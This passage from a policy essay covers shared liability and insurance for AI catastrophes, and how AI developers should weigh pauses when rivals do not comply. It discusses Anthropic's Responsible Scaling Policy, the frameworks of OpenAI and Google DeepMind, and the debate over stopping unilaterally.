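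That doubt is out of date. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, was already assessing a valuation of $965 billion in June. The $131 billion Anthropic had on hand would cover a $20 billion judgment more than six times over. But no pool of developers could cover the losses from a pandemic like COVID-19. Friedman cites an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion, about 15 times the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers.

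Trout concludes that inability to pay isn't the industry's main problem. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to others matter more. If so, shared liability will do more to protect victims than to change firms' behaviour, unless it comes with an institution that can impose conditions on its members.

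Trout (2025) would require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the largest companies would then supervise themselves. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would threaten to make commercial insurers cover them jointly at higher prices if they did not. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist develop the idea into a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but joined it after completing the 2025 study.

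The market won't produce this on its own. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic's insurance did not cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement in full (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

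Other proposals bring in money from outside the industry. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that mandatory private insurance pay first, a shared industry pool second and a federal backstop last. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Either could cover part of the $60 billion before X, Y and Z had to pay.

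### Levies for evaluators

Testing costs far less than a catastrophe, and the nuclear industry again offers a model for dividing the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget for 2026 is $971.5 million, and only about $152 million of that is exempt from recovery through fees, according to NRC. The commission charges applicants and licence holders for the work it does on their cases and collects most of the rest through annual fees (Federal Register, 2026). An AI developer could similarly pay for each test of its own model, plus an annual fee, based on its computing power, to fund research that serves everyone.

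Evaluators paid this way would not depend on a client's goodwill, whereas Accenture depends on Anthropic's. The burden would be slight. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue would have raised $17 million, more than Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor for all of 2024.

A levy is a poor way to pay for the damage itself. American oil companies pay a fixed charge per barrel into a fund for spills. Trout gives this as an example of the worst kind of moral hazard, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. Car insurers fund crash-test ratings because they pay the claims and so have a direct interest in accurate information, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. AI insurers might eventually fund evaluators too, but a levy could start funding them before insurers are willing to cover catastrophes.

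### Who would object, and how good the replies are

Careful firms will object to paying for harm caused by careless ones. The objection is reasonable, but if they don't pay, the victims do, and the victims had even less influence over the firm at fault. Discounts for safety and a right to repayment from that firm reduce the unfairness, though a bankrupt firm may never repay much. The objection is much stronger if the careful firms have no means of preventing the harm. A law that makes them liable should therefore also let their mutual insurer inspect each member and set conditions for its cover.

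Paying their full share could bankrupt small firms. If Z could pay only $4 billion of its $12 billion, the missing $8 billion would fall on X and Y, which would then owe $35 billion and $21 billion. Capping each firm's bill at a proportion of its assets would protect Z from ruin and stop one failure from causing others. Someone else would then have to cover the shortfall, which is a reason to have a federal backstop. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a small firm with a dangerous model is the least able to compensate its victims.

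Measurement is a harder problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk, and has difficulty meeting five more. The worst failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Trout replies that even a crude measure, such as the scale of a company's operations, discourages reckless expansion, and that an insurer can demand particular safeguards without knowing the exact risk. That is a fair defence of crude insurance prices, but it is less convincing when the choice of formula moves $18 billion onto Y, as in the table. The first version of any shared liability law should therefore have fairly low limits.

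Foreign developers could escape the pool and undercut its members. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law on compensation for AI harm is particularly undeveloped for harm that crosses borders. A government can require any company that sells models in its market to join the pool and deposit money there in advance, but it has little power over a developer that publishes its weights abroad and sells nothing. Treaties help, but slowly; the international convention that supplements compensation for nuclear accidents took from 1997 to 2015 to enter into force. The NRC estimates that the convention would contribute at most about $57 million after an American accident.

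## Deciding what a firm owes when others do not comply

A developer that stays out of an insurance pool or ignores a pause leaves its share of the work undone. The firms that do comply then need to know whether they owe the same as before, more because somebody has to fill the gap, or less because their own part may no longer achieve anything.

### Fair shares and slack

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that other people's failures should not make morality more demanding. He treats preventing harm as a joint project, in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. When the $1 billion bill for the testing laboratory was divided among the four firms by computing power, A owed $400 million, B $300 million, C $200 million and D $100 million. If B refuses to pay, the other firms owe no more than before under Murphy's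 limit, and the laboratory is $300 million short.

Murphy's limit is hard to accept when lives are at stake. Suppose two adults pass a pond in which two children are drowning, and one adult walks on. The other could easily save both children, but the limit allows her to stop after one. Anja Karnein argues in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that people in her position must also do the share that others leave undone. The adult who left has treated her unfairly, but the second child had no part in that. Zofia Stemplowska also defends a duty to do more in *Doing More than One's Fair Share* (2016). If A, C and D cover B's $300 million in proportion to their own shares, their full payments rise to about $571 million, $286 million and $143 million, and B owes each of them the amount it paid beyond its own share.

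Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no say in how developers divide the work, so there is a strong case for compliant firms to do the share that others neglect. But the extra burden can become unreasonable, and a firm that expects others to cover for it has a reason to default again. The compliant firms therefore need a way to collect what it owes them, such as a statute or a fee for using the laboratory.

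A pause is different because one firm can't halt another's training, however much it sacrifices. Murphy's view still helps because it limits the size of the sacrifice and requires people to use it where it does the most good. Suppose a joint three-month pause would cost a firm $2 billion, while pausing alone for three months would cost it $6 billion because customers would leave. If its rivals refuse to pause, Murphy's limit excuses the firm from the $6 billion pause. But even on this lenient view, it must spend up to $2 billion on whatever reduces the danger most, perhaps a shorter pause or better security.

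If a careful developer pauses alone and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may increase the danger. A firm that believes this would happen has a good reason not to pause, but it also has a motive to believe it, since the belief lets it keep training. The firm should be able to name the rival that would overtake it, say how soon that would happen, and explain why the rival is more dangerous.

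### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in response to this worry. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept this division.

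For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends much stricter protections for the industry than it plans to apply itself. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

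Anthropic says it removed the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

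Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not establish that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

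Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he acknowledged that moving away from implied commitments to pause was the biggest change. He also argued that the highest security levels were not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The company also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own thresholds, but a less convincing one for the new policy, in which Anthropic still judges whether a model is capable enough to trigger its remaining promises to delay.

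Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to the change and then became more positive. They point out that Anthropic's old promise was never unconditional. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The main change is therefore that Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them.

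They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than a report admitting that the risk is high. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting duties. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was binding. Williams and Freund share some of that concern, but prefer an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. They think Anthropic could still have made unconditional promises that cost little, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

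One view is that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. A fourth option was to promise a pause of fixed length and resume if nobody else paused. This would have been much less burdensome than an open-ended promise and still given rivals a public signal.

### Appendix A, clause by clause

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three clauses apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to AI research plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress.

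| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
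| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does | One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything |

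In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is what most people mean by a race. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. In April it added an explicit statement that it might pause outside the listed situations, which is welcome but does not commit it to doing so.

Even the promise to delay while in the lead is weaker than it looks. Rivals may be only a few months behind, so the word "soon" could rule out a delay from the start. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear enough, and it concedes that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies. Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, because a model does not count as highly capable if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other causes slow it by as much.

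The policy does attach conditions to using rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's risk is high but proceeds largely because its own models add little to it, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body set up to guard its mission, must both approve the report. Since April the trust can also request an outside review. These requirements don't prevent the company from proceeding with a dangerous model, but they make it publish its reasoning, with some redactions, so that others can dispute it.

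### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals' conduct

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition limits the damage, but two firms that each stay slightly above a careless third could still end up far below a safe level.

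Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It has no list like OpenAI's of the conditions under which the company may fall short. Together, the companies' clauses could leave each waiting for the others, since Google DeepMind might hold back until its rivals act and Anthropic promises to match its competitors only once all of them are careful.

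### The dispute over stopping alone

Around the start of November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think AI companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. They also think worried employees should quit, including those who do safety work, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

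Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore comes from Plan C, in which the race continues and the more careful companies try to make their models safe. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that SURA ruins Plan C by removing the careful companies and employees from the race, and that it also makes Plan A less likely. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only given some combination of further beliefs, for example that making AI safe during a race is nearly hopeless, or that racing is wrong in itself.

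Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects moderate versions of SURA to help even under Plan C, and thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), arguing that Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. This is a serious problem for Plan C, since nearly every developer can justify accelerating in the same way.

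Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a limited and reversible pause:

- One leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too.
- It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and offers to improve the definition with other companies and countries later.
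- It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
- It resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause.

This version meets much of Alexander's objection. The company keeps its safety researchers and its income, and if nobody follows, it returns to the race somewhat further back. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow. Let *f* be that chance. Let *p* be the firm's chance of being first to build a dangerously capable system if it never stops, and *p′* its chance if it stops for a while and then resumes. The risk of catastrophe is *a* if this firm is first, *b* if a rival is, and *m* if all of them pause. Trying a pause then lowers the overall risk when

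$$f > \frac{(p-p')(b-a)}{(b-m)-p'(b-a)}$$

Suppose the firm has a 50 percent chance of being first, and the risks are 20 percent if it wins, 30 percent if a rival wins and 5 percent if everyone pauses. If it leaves the race for good, its chance of being first, *p′*, is zero, and the chance that others follow must exceed 20 percent for stopping to reduce the overall risk. If it stops briefly and resumes with a 45 percent chance of being first, the threshold is about 2.4 percent. For a much safer firm, with a risk of 10 percent, stopping adds more risk if rivals continue, so the thresholds rise to 40 percent for leaving and about 6 percent for a brief pause. If the firm is no safer than its rivals, any chance of being followed is enough.

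The inputs are invented, but they make the disagreement clearer. Alexander's case is reasonable against a permanent exit by an unusually careful company, but much weaker against a short, reversible pause. The formula leaves out some risks of pausing. A failed pause might convince politicians that pauses don't work, or a rival might use the time to win over the company's customers and hire its staff.

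Irving also disputes the idea that companies would more readily agree to a conditional pause than to an actual one. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. He is probably right, but his own plan has a similar weakness, because a company that has paused must judge whether others have really done so before deciding to resume. It could avoid much of this difficulty by setting a date on which it will resume unless named rivals have publicly stopped.

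The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies second only to a mutual pause that includes governments. An agreement among companies would run into antitrust law, whereas a company can begin Irving's version by itself.

### What single firms have done

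OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack in response to its own accident, and the pause did not depend on what rivals did. A rival that wanted to match the pause would need to know which training runs stopped and when they would resume. OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but shelving a model does less to slow the race than halting training.

Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026 are easier to assess, although news reports described them differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said the delay would improve security and alignment and was not a response to a specific incident. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the first and largest stage of training had moved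 from November to January.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a halt to the general release of new advanced models. The halt has no fixed length. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reported that it would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harm. The halt leaves room for a limited release, and existing models stay on sale.

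| Measure | What stopped | Length | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Its own training | Temporary | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model | Open | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of the next large training run | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's release halt | General release of new advanced models | Until internal systems improve | Anthropic |

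Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors seemed untroubled by the potential cost of idle chips. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. One day's share price can't show what a longer halt would cost, but the rise weakens the claim that shareholders will punish any delay.

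Rivals did not visibly follow, and the White House deadlines of 3 December included no slowdown. Rivals have more readily followed examples that demand less of them. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Altman quickly said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This plausibly works for practices that attract staff and place little burden on the company, but it may do much less to encourage a pause, which is far more burdensome.

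David Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government was partly fair, since both can take steps alone. But a company can decline to stop for a long period and still sincerely want a law, because the law would also stop its rivals. The challenge would test sincerity better if it asked for a short pause with a public invitation for rivals to match it.

### Checking a conditional commitment

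"We will slow down if others do" can describe a serious plan or an intention to do nothing. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. What event triggers the promise, in terms an outsider can check?
2. Which firms have to act, by name or by a measurable description?
3. Who decides whether they have done so?
4. By what date must the company act, and when may it resume?

The promises that Anthropic and its chief executive have made do poorly on these questions.

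| Promise | Trigger | Other firms | Judge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To delay while Anthropic leads | A highly capable model and no competitor close behind | Unnamed competitors | Anthropic | None |
| To match careful competitors | All of them can argue strongly that their models are safe | Unnamed competitors | Anthropic | None |
| To support a verified global freeze | A freeze that includes China | Developers worldwide | Not specified | None |

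Missing answers don't prove bad faith, because nobody can yet verify a pause at every firm, and a firm may not know in advance what evidence it will have. But a firm can provide most of the answers today. For example, Firm A could announce that it will start no training run above 10²⁶ operations between 1 March and 31 May. It would extend the pause to 30 November if Firms B and C announced an equivalent one by 15 May and an independent evaluator confirmed it. Otherwise it would resume on 1 June.

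Naming rivals in a promise makes it clearer but legally riskier. The FTC has acted against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices together, even when nobody accepted, and an invitation to stop training might draw its attention too. Firm A could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before announcing the extension. The initial three-month halt does not depend on other firms, so Firm A could begin it while waiting for the answer.
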